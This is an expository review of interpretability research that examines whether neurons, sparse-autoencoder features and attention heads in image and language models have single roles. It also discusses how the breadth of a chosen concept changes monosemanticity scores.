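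If networks do as well without selective units, why do they learn them? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity while training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part. Ablating selective neurons in the early and middle parts did more harm in the first epochs than later, though this trend was weak in one of the three blocks of layers they tested. Even in those first epochs, ablating random neurons did more harm than ablating selective ones.

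Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in those parts of the network, starting at different points in training. A strong penalty ($\alpha = -20$) from the beginning made the network learn much less well, but the same penalty made almost no difference if it started after the first epoch or later. They conclude that most of the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from a stage when the network needed them. They suspect that the neurons provide a crude shortcut at first, because the layers are all doing much the same thing, but they don't know how this helps later learning.

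The timing result depends on the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha = -1$, starting the penalty after five epochs instead of at the beginning made little difference. A very strong penalty may therefore disrupt the first epoch in some way that has little to do with selectivity. The improvement in ResNet18 under mild penalties is compatible with both this explanation and one based on selectivity.

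None of this shows that a particular selective unit is useless. Even if one network learns to classify buses without a bus unit, another network that has one may rely on it. The correlations are averages over many units, and they are based on overall loss, which a unit that serves one class out of 1,000 barely affects. They also cover only selectivity for the labelled classes, so a unit for curved edges or wheels could score low and still have a clear job. Morcos and colleagues say that their results may not apply to units that are selective for such features.

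The experiments show that a unit's high selectivity does not establish that it is important. How unreliable the inference is seems to depend on where the unit is in the network. Throughout training, ablating selective units in the last part of ResNet-50 did more damage than ablating random ones, as one would expect so close to the output. The sense-selective neurons in GPT-2 also mattered more than random ones. Researchers can therefore use selectivity to choose which units to test, but they still need to test whether those units are important.

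### What a unit writes

Ablation experiments take time, and they need text on which to run the model. For units that always write in the same direction, there is a cheaper way to guess their effect. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If $d$ is the vector that a neuron or a learned feature adds and $u_v$ is the column of the matrix for token $v$, then

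$$s_v = d \cdot u_v$$

estimates how far the unit pushes the model towards $v$. Sorting the vocabulary by $s_v$ gives a list of the tokens that the unit promotes most. If they are all words for coldness, the unit probably has something to do with cold.

With thousands of units, researchers need numbers that summarise these lists. Kurtosis measures whether a few tokens stand far apart from the rest:

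$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of } (s_v - \mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. It is 3 if the scores follow a bell curve. If ten tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 are 15 standard deviations above the others, it rises to about 12. But the fourth power removes the sign, so a unit that suppresses ten tokens gets the same value as one that promotes them. Kurtosis also takes no account of which tokens they are, and ten unrelated words would do as well as ten words for cold.

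Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared 23 measures and chose three that overlap only moderately:

- Entropy over the top 100 tokens. They convert the 100 highest scores into probabilities $p_i$ and calculate $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. This is near 0 if one token dominates and 4.6 if all 100 are equal.
- Spelling similarity of the top ten tokens. For each pair, they count the single-letter changes needed to turn one token into the other, divide by the length of the longer one and subtract the result from 1. They then average over the pairs.
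- Similarity in meaning of the top ten tokens, measured by the average cosine similarity of the model's own vectors for them.

The spelling measure gives "http" and "https" a similarity of 0.8, but "cold" and "ice" a similarity of 0. Comparing the model's own vectors can detect related meanings that the spelling measure misses, including translations. Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if it passes a threshold on all three measures. One feature that passed promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", and another promotes "your" in several languages. A third promotes "Ex", "ex", "EXC" and "eks", which share some letters but no obvious meaning. The tokens promoted by a "semantic" feature are therefore related in some way, but possibly only by spelling.

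Liu and Deng applied the measures to SAEs trained on two Gemma-2 models and on Llama-3.1-8B. About a quarter of the Gemma features passed, but the exact share means little because it depends on the thresholds. For the larger Gemma model, it ranged from 10% to 50% depending on how strict they were. The pattern across layers changed much less with the thresholds. In Gemma, more features passed in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama, almost none passed in the first layers and over half did in the last.

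They explain the difference using each SAE feature's encoder direction, which determines when the feature fires. They compared these directions with the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. In Llama, many early features matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the layers. The features go from recognising input tokens in the early layers to predicting output tokens in the late ones. Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, so the two comparisons give similar results.

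To check whether the lists predict real effects, Liu and Deng ablated about 100 "semantic" features in each of 16 layers, using the text on which each feature fires most strongly. Removing a feature typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, while removing a "non-semantic" feature at the same position changed that logit by only 0.02 to 0.13. The direct effect is clearly real, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of feature. Liu and Deng chose text that strongly activates the semantic feature, and they matched the non-semantic feature for the length of its decoder direction, not for how active it was. Much of the difference could therefore come from removing a larger vector.

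A feature whose top tokens make no sense may still have a clear job. Liu and Deng examined how each feature's decoder direction would affect attention in the next layer. They found that some features strongly influence which tokens a given token attends to, while others increase the attention a token receives. Ablating these features changed the predicted attention far more than ablating others did. In Gemma, features that failed the token test tended to influence attention more than those that passed. A list of promoted tokens shows only what a unit would do if its output went straight to the end of the model, so it can miss most of what a unit in the middle layers does.

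### Two features with nearly the same effect

Researchers can get different counts of concepts depending on whether they look at when units fire or at what they write. Zhang and Wang describe two features from an SAE with 65,000 features, trained on the language model Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives, such as "whose" and the ending "'s". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Based on this activity, a researcher would describe them as two specialised features.

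But their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, so they add similar vectors to the residual stream. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, in which two features write nearly the same thing but fire in different contexts. Unlike feature absorption, sharding doesn't require one feature to be broader than the other.

They tested the effect directly:

1. They wrote 20 openings that call for a noun, such as "The committee's primary" and "Her stated", and kept the 18 where neither feature was active on the last word.
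2. At that word, they added one feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, scaled to about 5% of the stream's usual length. They then did the same with the other feature.
3. They measured the change in the logit for "aim" as the next word.

The "the" feature raised the logit by 0.56 on average and the possessives feature by 0.61. The increases were about 0.47 higher than those from two control features that fired equally often but wrote in different directions. Across the 18 openings, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

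That last figure doesn't prove that the features do the same thing, because it concerns a single word, which Zhang and Wang had picked after some exploration. Both sets of changes were also mostly positive, and two lists of mostly positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity. The decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, so they still differ considerably. If both have length 1, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has a length of about 0.67. The experiment shows that the features have one effect in common, but nobody has yet compared their effects on the rest of the vocabulary.

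Such pairs are not rare, though it is hard to say how common they are. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of pairs with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 fired in largely separate places. But so did 80% of pairs with unrelated directions, because most features rarely fire together. Zhang and Wang therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify whether the two features in each pair responded to different kinds of one broader thing, without labelling the controls. The answer was yes for about 16% of the similar pairs that fired separately and 3% of the controls, and undecided in over half of the cases. One pair with a yes answer had a feature for "they" and a feature for "he" and "she".

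In Zhang and Wang's view, the encoder determines when a feature fires and the decoder specifies its concept, so the first feature is for whatever it writes rather than for "the". The two features would then share one concept, perhaps "a noun is coming". This fits the way the model works, since later layers receive only what a feature writes, not the reason it fired. It would also assign a single concept to the neuron that pushes the model towards "John" in texts about a password cracker and a Gospel.

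A feature that fires only on "the" would be a poor detector of upcoming nouns, because it misses every noun that follows "whose" or "my". Judging the feature by its decoder alone would therefore make its sensitivity look very low, even though it does a narrower job quite reliably. Liu and Deng treat a feature as a pair of directions, one for reading and one for writing, and allow either to be interpretable without the other. This seems the better choice for describing a computation. The feature's job is then "after 'the', make words like 'aim' more likely", which states both a condition and an effect.

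The choice also affects which experiment can settle the question. Ablating a feature changes the model only where that feature is already active. Ablating the "the" feature would probably change predictions after "the" but not after possessives, so it could pass the double test as a specialised unit. Adding its direction where it is inactive, as Zhang and Wang did, reveals the effect it shares with the other feature. Removing that effect from the model would require ablating both features, and it would be hard to tell that they belong together from the texts on which each one fires.

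## Does an attention head have a single role?

Attention heads are harder to judge than neurons because they have no single activation to explain. A head's attention pattern (the weight it gives each available token) may look specialised even if the vectors it writes do not, or the reverse. A head that always attends to the previous token has a regular pattern, but it may pass on a verb's tense in one sentence and part of a web address in the next. A head in an image model might write only colour information while attending to a different part of each picture.

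The pattern comes from a matching process. The head turns the token it is working on, at position $t$, into a query vector $q_t$, and turns each token it can attend to into a key vector $k_s$. The attention weights are

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_r e^{q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The weights have to add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. When it has nothing useful to add, it usually attends to a "sink", such as the marker at the start of the text, and writes a vector that has little effect. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that about 60% of all attention in the language model Mistral-7B went to sinks, though this figure counts all of the first 64 tokens of each passage as sinks. Anyone who describes a head by where most of its attention goes may therefore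 be describing what it does when it is idle.

### How researchers assign a role

The easiest method is to design inputs on which a particular role would produce a distinctive pattern. To look for induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They then compute each head's induction score, which is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. A high score shows that a head can do induction, but a head that also does something else on ordinary text could score just as well.

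Attention patterns are also weak evidence about what a model uses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how researchers learned this. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could lead to the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little. Michel and colleagues found that year, by ablating heads, that those with the highest attention weights weren't necessarily the most important. Many researchers now also examine a head's output, or test the effect of ablating the head or replacing one of its vectors.

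Attention patterns can still show how regular a head is on ordinary text. Oskin examined all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B while the model read passages from four novels. Leaving out attention sinks, Oskin sorted each head's attention into 12 operations according to which token received it, such as the previous token, tokens 9 to 16 back, or the matching quotation mark. In the median head, the largest operation accounted for only 23% of the attention, and just one head came close to having a single operation.

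Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once, but five of the 12 operations are ranges of distance within the nearest 64 tokens. A head whose attention faded smoothly with distance would be split among them and look mixed, although "reads nearby text" might describe it well. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads fell almost entirely into one family, local reading, while the other 833 still mixed families. These figures measure only where the heads attend, not how many different things they write.

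### Ten features for each head in GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues surveyed what heads write. They examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small using SAEs trained on the attention layers' outputs. An SAE feature belongs to a whole layer, so they first needed a way to credit it to particular heads. The SAEs work on a long vector in which the outputs of the layer's 12 heads lie side by side, so each feature's decoder direction also has 12 slices. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share of the feature is

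$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For example, if the slices for three heads have lengths of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 0.6.

For each head, they took the ten features with the highest shares and judged whether these had a common theme. All the top features of head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11) fitted the role of attending to the previous token, and those of head 8.1 concerned copying prepositions. Most heads were less tidy:

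| Top ten features | Number of heads |
|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| More mixed | 118 |

Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks, because only the first 14 heads were candidates for having a single role.

This criterion is hard to meet because one feature that doesn't fit rules a head out. In a separate check, only about 80% of randomly chosen features were interpretable. If each of a head's ten features had an independent 80% chance of being interpretable, all ten would be interpretable in only $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of heads, even if every head had a single role. That is close to the 10% that Kissane and colleagues found.

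However, the rest of the table suggests that uninterpretable features aren't the main explanation. If they were, about 57% of heads should have had one or two exceptions, but only 8 of the 144 did. The conclusion that most heads have several roles therefore looks sound, but the 90% figure is less certain.

The method could also miss roles. It uses only ten features per head, and the ranking doesn't account for how often a feature fires or how much it matters to the model. Features that depend on one head also rank higher, so the method misses work that several heads do together. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence for a single role. They also relied on a person's judgement of what counts as related. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 track the subject of the text, but the subjects vary, and the annotator classed the head as polysemantic.

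Kissane and colleagues checked their verdict on one head, 10.2, without using SAEs. Its top features suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and predicts the jumble of characters that ends some web addresses. They made a set of test texts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss for both tasks. This is good evidence that the head does both, though it covers only one of the 130 heads that failed the criterion. They also compared head 10.2 only with the other heads in its layer, so the test doesn't show how much the whole model relies on it for either task.

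### When one name covers different jobs

GPT-2 Small has several induction heads, and it was unclear why. Two of them, heads 5.1 and 5.5, are in the same layer. The top features of head 5.1 suggested that it performs induction only when more than one token matches earlier text. In "A B C ... A B", the last two tokens both match, which is stronger evidence that C comes next than a single matching token would be.

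Kissane and colleagues confirmed the difference using random repeated tokens. Head 5.1's induction score was below 0.3 with one matching token but rose above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token. They then found longer matches in real text and replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

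The heads' outputs fit the same account. Head 5.1 raises the score of the correct next token much more when the match is longer, whereas head 5.5 raises it by about the same amount regardless of length. Both would count as induction heads under the standard test, which would not detect this division of labour. The experiments compared two versions of one task, so they don't show that either head does only induction.

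A head's name may also describe what it does on only some of the inputs used to identify its role. For example, if a text mentions "John and Mary" and later breaks off after "John gave some milk to", the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified "S-inhibition heads", which make later heads attend less to the repeated name (S, here "John"). Kissane and colleagues traced one route through such a head, 8.6, and found that this description fit when the repeated name was the one after "and". When the repeated name came before "and", as in this example, the route instead increased attention to the other name, which also helps the model choose the right name.

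### A control that changed a verdict

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 Small that test whether a token has appeared before. Each set of three test sentences had one that repeated a word ("the doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine"), one that replaced the second "doctor" with a synonym such as "physician", and one with no repeated content words. Balogh defined a head's selectivity as its average attention from a repeated word to the first occurrence, divided by its average attention from a new word to a random earlier position.

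Four heads had selectivities of 146 (L0H1), 74 (L0H5), 53 (L1H11) and 51 (L3H0), while the next highest was 2.7. The four almost never missed a repeated word, and Balogh compared them to Bloom filters, a compact way to record which items have been seen. A Bloom filter never misses an item it has recorded, but as it fills up, it wrongly identifies new items as already seen more often.

If the comparison was right, false alarms should increase with the number of distinct tokens in the text. Balogh tested this, counting a false alarm whenever a new token gave more than 0.1 of its total attention to the earlier tokens being tested. L3H0 at first followed the predicted curve almost perfectly. But the texts with more distinct tokens were also longer, so Balogh repeated the experiment with every text padded to 200 tokens.

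| Different tokens | L0H5 | L0H1 | L1H11 | L3H0 | Ordinary heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 1.3% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 0% | 1.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 0.7% | 4.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

L3H0 gave a false alarm every time, even with only five different tokens, as did heads unrelated to repetition. Balogh therefore reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends to all earlier text and attributed the original curve to the length of the texts.

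The control shows that L3H0 does not cleanly test whether a token has appeared before, but the new label may go too far. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier text would have a selectivity of about 1, and L3H0's was 51. L3H0 also attended about 15 times as strongly to repeated tokens in Wikipedia articles. It may concentrate on a repeated token when there is one and otherwise spread its attention. Kissane and colleagues had linked eight of its top ten features to repeated tokens, which supports this reading. However, it ranked only 50th of 144 when Balogh scored all the heads for attention to repeated tokens.

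The case for L1H11 is also weaker than it looks. The head gives as many false alarms as an ordinary head once the text has 50 different tokens. Balogh reports a perfect fit to the Bloom filter formula, but the fit used five points and two adjustable numbers, and three of the points were at 100%. L0H1 and L0H5 are much more convincing detectors of repetition, though they make too few mistakes for a Bloom filter of their size.

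To find out whether the heads do anything else, Balogh ablated the candidates together, apparently including L3H0, and measured the change in perplexity:

| Replacement for the heads' output | Text with repeats | Text without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | +14.3% | −0.3% |
| Average output | +9.3% | +13.0% |

The first row suggests that the heads matter only for repetition, while the second suggests they matter at least as much elsewhere. Balogh trusts the second and concludes that the heads contribute to other processing. L3H0 had almost no effect when ablated alone, so it probably doesn't explain the result. But the heads' average output may carry a weak "seen before" signal, which could hurt performance on text without repeats. The heads probably do have other roles, but this experiment can't show how large those roles are.

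The survey by Kissane and colleagues gives separate evidence about two of these heads. Nine of the top ten features of L0H5 concerned repeated tokens, which agrees with Balogh. The top six features of L0H1 were all variants of the word "of". This description and Balogh's may be compatible, although they sound different, because "of" is one of the most frequently repeated words in English.

### Heads that filter lists

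Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, which has only about 100 million parameters. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion. They found a group of heads that pick out the items in a list that meet a condition, such as being a fruit. They tested the heads by moving query vectors between prompts:

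1. They gave the model a list and asked it to find the fruit, then saved each head's query vector at the end of the prompt.
2. They gave it a different list and asked for a vehicle, but replaced the query vectors of the chosen heads with the saved ones.
3. They checked whether the model now chose the fruit from the second list.

This worked 86% of the time with 79 heads, under 2% of the total, and never with the same number of random heads. This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because the researchers predicted a specific new answer and not just a worse one. They had also chosen the heads for their effect on the answer, without looking at their attention, and the heads' combined attention fell on the matching items.

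The same heads could find people by profession 84% of the time, landmarks by country 58% and people by nationality 50%. They could find rhyming words only 4% of the time, which suggests that they filter by meaning and not by sound. The heads perform the same operation each time, and only the condition in the query vector changes. Someone who only listed the words they attend to might call them polysemantic, because the list would include fruit, vehicles and actors.

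The heads aren't responsible for all filtering. Ablating them reduced accuracy at choosing an item from 100% to 22.5%, while ablating random heads left it at 99.6%. But ablating the heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues had identified for counting matching items reduced accuracy only to about 90%. When the question came before the list, moving the query vectors had almost no effect, because the model had already marked the matching items while processing them.

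Researchers studying filter heads also tested heads already known for other roles, such as induction, and found that these could hardly filter. This result doesn't show whether filter heads can also perform those other roles. All the experiments involved lists, so they would have missed a second role in ordinary prose or computer code.

### Heads for words with two meanings

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, varied their inputs more deliberately. They looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In one head of Pythia-14M, a tiny language model, 76% of the attention from the ambiguous word went to the word that settled its meaning.

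In these phrases the helpful word always comes right before the ambiguous one, so the head might simply attend to the previous token. Rivière and Trott changed the phrases to ones like "friendly sort of lamb", and the head then attended mostly to "of". A second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". But neither head reliably attended to the helpful word when it was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", where the model relied on other heads. In the larger Pythia-410M, several heads attended to the helpful word in both cases.

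Rivière and Trott then disabled the heads' query and key matrices, so that attention no longer depended on which words were present. They measured how well the model's internal vectors predicted people's ratings of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. In the 14M model, disabling these heads lowered the score more than disabling other heads in the same layer, and the difference was about 21% of the intact model's score. In the 410M model, the difference averaged under 1%, and there was none in the layer that predicted the ratings best. Disabling the heads with the more general pattern, those in the 410M model, therefore had less effect, probably because that model has 16 times as many heads and some overlap in what they do.

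The tests rule out several simpler descriptions of the heads, but not the broader one that they connect nouns with their descriptions. A head that links "marinated" to the ambiguous word "lamb" may do the same for "pork", which isn't ambiguous. Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads treat both words alike. If they do, interpreting ambiguous words is only one use of this broader role.

### Scoring heads in an image model

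Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, score heads by what they write, using the last four layers of a version of CLIP. An existing method first gives each head a ranked list of phrases that describe its output. Ma and colleagues then assign each phrase to the closest of a set of concepts, such as colour, shape, texture, object and location. If $p_j$ is the share of a head's phrases assigned to concept $j$, its concept entropy is

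$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

A head's score is 0 if every phrase belongs to one concept, 1 if the phrases are split evenly between two, and 2.32 if they are split evenly among five. Heads with low scores count as specialised, those with high scores as general, and those in between as mixed.

Some of the specialised heads are easy to recognise. One has phrases about red, yellow, blue and charcoal grey, and another about photographs taken in Scotland, Barcelona and Tokyo. The "object" head is less persuasive, because its phrases mention a stick, a cup, a bonnet, a trampoline and a shoelace. It counts as specialised because "object" is one of the concepts, but a neuron with the same list would probably count as polysemantic.

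Ma and colleagues used the scores to decide which heads new information could reach when they adapted CLIP to new tasks. The adapted model's combined accuracy on familiar and new classes was 82.7%, compared with 80.7% when they shielded every head from the new information and 80.9% when they shielded none. So the scores are useful, but assigning the same roles to heads at random would have been a better control. The experiment also doesn't test whether a "colour" head affects anything besides colour.

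### Is the head the right unit?

Researchers who look for further roles often find them. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that some heads in translation models attend to several relations between words, or improve translation when researchers strengthen the heads' attention to those relations. In EuroLLM 1.7B, for example, one head attended strongly to the same relation for both formality and inflection. The study covered a limited set of relations, so the heads may have other roles too.

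Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object to the practice of giving each head a name, partly because heads have several roles. They split each head into smaller parts using singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Leaving out position, the match between a query and a key becomes

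$$q_t \cdot k_s = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot h_t)(v_i \cdot h_s)$$

Each term responds to one property, $u_i$, in the attending token and another, $v_i$, in the token that receives the attention, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. One term might match "he" with men's names, while another in the same head matches "is" with singular nouns. Cho and colleagues similarly split the matrix that determines what the head writes, and use a language model to describe the resulting directions.

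Different terms of the decomposition can dominate on different texts, which explains how one head can do different jobs. But the decomposition requires the directions $u_i$ to be perpendicular to one another, and likewise the $v_i$, and a model's concepts need not be. A single term could therefore be as mixed as the head it came from. Splitting heads also doesn't help with roles that several heads share, which is why Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on whole layers.

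## How does the breadth of the chosen concept change the verdict?

A neuron that fires for both cats and dogs is monosemantic if the concept is "mammal" but polysemantic if each species counts as a separate concept. Dravid and colleagues give this example to explain why they don't treat monosemanticity as a fixed, formal property. The verdict depends on the concept's granularity (how broad or narrow it is). Similarly, two attention heads in GPT-2 Small share a role if the role is "induction", but not if long and short matches count as different roles.

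### Merging two classes

Units P and Q, from the discussion of selectivity measures, make it easy to calculate how much a score depends on this choice. P averages 1.0 on class A and 0.1 on each of the nine others. Q averages 1.0 on A, 0.9 on B and 0 on the rest. Suppose A is "cat" and B is "dog", and someone merges them into a single class. The ten classes were equally common, so each unit's average on the merged class is halfway between its averages on A and B:

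| Unit | Average on merged class | Average on the other eight | Selectivity index before | Selectivity index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Q | 0.95 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Although neither unit has changed, Q now has a perfect score, and P looks less specialised because it barely responds to half of the merged class.

The score can rise even when the merged classes don't belong together. Merging A with class C instead, say cats with teapots, still raises Q's score, to 0.87, and makes B its preferred class. Unlike this score, mutual information can never rise when classes are merged, because the merged labels carry less information than the original ones. If each unit always outputs its average for the class shown, merging A and B lowers P's mutual information from 0.47 to 0.27 bits and Q's from 0.92 to 0.72.

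In practice, researchers often leave the choice to whoever labelled the dataset. ImageNet divides dogs into about a hundred kinds, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues note in *Zoom In* (2020). A unit that responded equally to 100 breeds and to nothing else would be a perfect dog detector, but its class selectivity index would be only 0.82, the same as for P and Q before the merger. If the 100 images that activated it most were drawn at random from those breeds, they would include about 63 breeds. Its score on the index that Rafegas and colleagues use would then be 0.37, well below the 0.6 they consider very selective.

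Measures that need no labels can involve the same choice without making it explicit. The MonoSemanticity score, for example, uses an outside encoder to decide which images are similar. The cat-and-dog neuron will look monosemantic if the encoder places cats close to dogs, but not if it keeps species apart. The Tversky score from Filus and Pokuciński similarly depends on which distinctions the SAE's other features capture.

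### Can a broad enough label rescue any unit?

If the label "mammal" can make a polysemantic neuron count as monosemantic, then "cat face or car front" presumably can too. Anyone can list whatever activates a unit and call the list a concept. The unit will then have perfect specificity and sensitivity, because the concept is defined by what activates the unit.

Specificity is especially easy to inflate. If every case of concept $C$ is also a case of a broader concept $C'$, then

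$$P(C' \mid F) \geq P(C \mid F)$$

where $F$ means that the unit fires. Broadening the concept can only help, and the label "image" gets 100% for every unit in an image network. Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed this on two layers of ResNet-18, an image network. When they added wrong labels to a neuron's concept, its specificity didn't fall for a single neuron. Sensitivity caught this error for nearly every neuron, but it did badly on the opposite one. When they deleted half the correct labels at random, it fell for only 45% to 48% of neurons, about what one would expect by chance, since random deletion leaves the share of labelled cases that activate the neuron roughly unchanged.

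The F1 score measures how well a description matches when a neuron fires, but not whether the description names one concept. A label as broad as "image" gets a low score. However, if a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, "cat face or car front" would rightly score higher than "cat face", because it better describes when the neuron fires.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for such unions deliberately. For each neuron in an image network, they looked for the logical formula that best matched the neuron's firing. Each formula could join up to ten labelled concepts with words such as OR. The method can correct a label that is too narrow. For example, it showed that one neuron that had looked like a bullring detector responded to fields in general. But it doesn't show whether the concepts in a formula belong together, so they inspected the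 formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons themselves. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated ones.

That judgement was debatable for many neurons. In 28 of those with a "meaningful" combination, the concepts' names had no obvious connection, and the inspectors accepted the combination because they saw a shared perceptual pattern. If the names had to be related, those 28 neurons would count as polysemantic, and the polysemantic share would rise from 31% to about 53%. A better search wouldn't settle the matter. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) offers one but still describes formulas of this kind as only partly capturing what neurons with several meanings do.

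A union of concepts can fit a unit's activations even when the network has learned nothing. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extended the search to weaker activations, which often produced labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". Untrained networks produced similar labels at every level of activation, so the researchers call activations with such labels "unspecialized". Human judgement has a similar problem. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, a 2021 study found that people saw coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

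A broad label chosen after seeing the examples needs further evidence, because other labels may fit them too. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the output of CLIP and found a neuron that responds to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks. They describe the shared concept as fastening or linking. This may be right, but "things with loops" also fits the list, and "jewellery and hardware" nearly does.

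Their scores can't distinguish these labels. A language model described what each neuron's 20 strongest images had in common, and two language models then judged whether the description fitted captions of the same 20 images. The average score was about 0.83 across 430 neurons, which the researchers had picked partly for having similar top images. The test didn't involve predicting how a neuron would respond to a new image, so a label that was too broad would not have lowered the score.

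### Telling a broad concept from an arbitrary union

The obvious remedy is to try members of the concept that nobody has tried yet. A mammal neuron should fire for horses, but so should a neuron for fur, so the most useful examples are those on which the rival labels disagree. Suppose researchers have tested a neuron only on cats and dogs. These are the predictions of four possible labels:

| Proposed concept | Horse | Whale | Goldfish | Fur coat |
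|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Pet | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Fur | Fires | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Cat or dog | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

A zip or a bottle of glue would test the fastening neuron in the same way, since both fasten things and neither has a loop.

Olah and colleagues had written that the cat-and-car neuron "isn't responding to some commonality of cars and cat faces". Cammarata's account is that the neuron responds to V shapes, which predicts that other V-shaped things will excite it too. A list of cats and cars doesn't make that prediction, so the V-shape account is more than an arbitrary way to save the claim that the neuron is specialised for one concept.

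But testing a neuron on new members of a concept can mislead. A neuron for cats and cars will probably fire for lions and vans too, so a success is weak evidence if the new examples closely resemble the old ones. If the neuron fails to fire for horses, another unit may respond to them instead. If it fails to fire for whales, the model may group them with fish, in which case the neuron could still represent the model's own version of "mammal".

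Researchers also need to test inputs that resemble the concept but fall just outside it. Olah and colleagues did this for neurons in Inception v1 that seemed to detect curves. They used artificial images to check that the neurons did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. They also rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron, which gradually stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started.

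Near neighbours can reveal that a label is too broad, but not that a neuron responds to a union of concepts, because a neuron for cats and cars might not respond to rabbits or bicycles. The neighbours also have to be close. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most strongly, then asked it to pick which of ten new images would also activate the neuron. The model was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the five correct answers were the images with the next strongest activations, and the other five came at random from the half of the dataset with weaker activations. The label "mammal" could do well on this test even if the neuron responded only to cats and dogs.

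Researchers can also check whether later layers process a neuron's response to cats in the same way as its response to cars. The direction the neuron writes in doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it is always the same.

Olah and colleagues describe two circuits in Inception v1 in which neurons combine things the network had already distinguished. One circuit detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, which inhibit each other over three layers before neurons that respond to both combine them. In the other, a neuron detects cars by the presence of windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Naming objects depends little on which way a dog faces, but it does require distinguishing dogs from cars, which Olah and colleagues think the network can still do as long as the two rarely appear together.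 They therefore count the dog-head neuron as representing a genuine concept with several "facets" and the dog-and-car neurons as polysemantic.

A union looks arbitrary if later layers separate the concepts in it. This is probably the best of the tests because it doesn't depend on what people find similar, but it is laborious. The neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron model also passes it despite responding to two unrelated features, A and B, because nothing later in the model can separate them.

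A shared effect can also be trivial, as when only a first name connects a password cracker with a Gospel. And two effects will look equal whenever both are close to zero. Ait Hou and Hwa found that ablating one group of neurons in GPT-2 affected two senses of the word "match" almost equally, but in their larger test, ablating neurons of this kind changed little for either sense.

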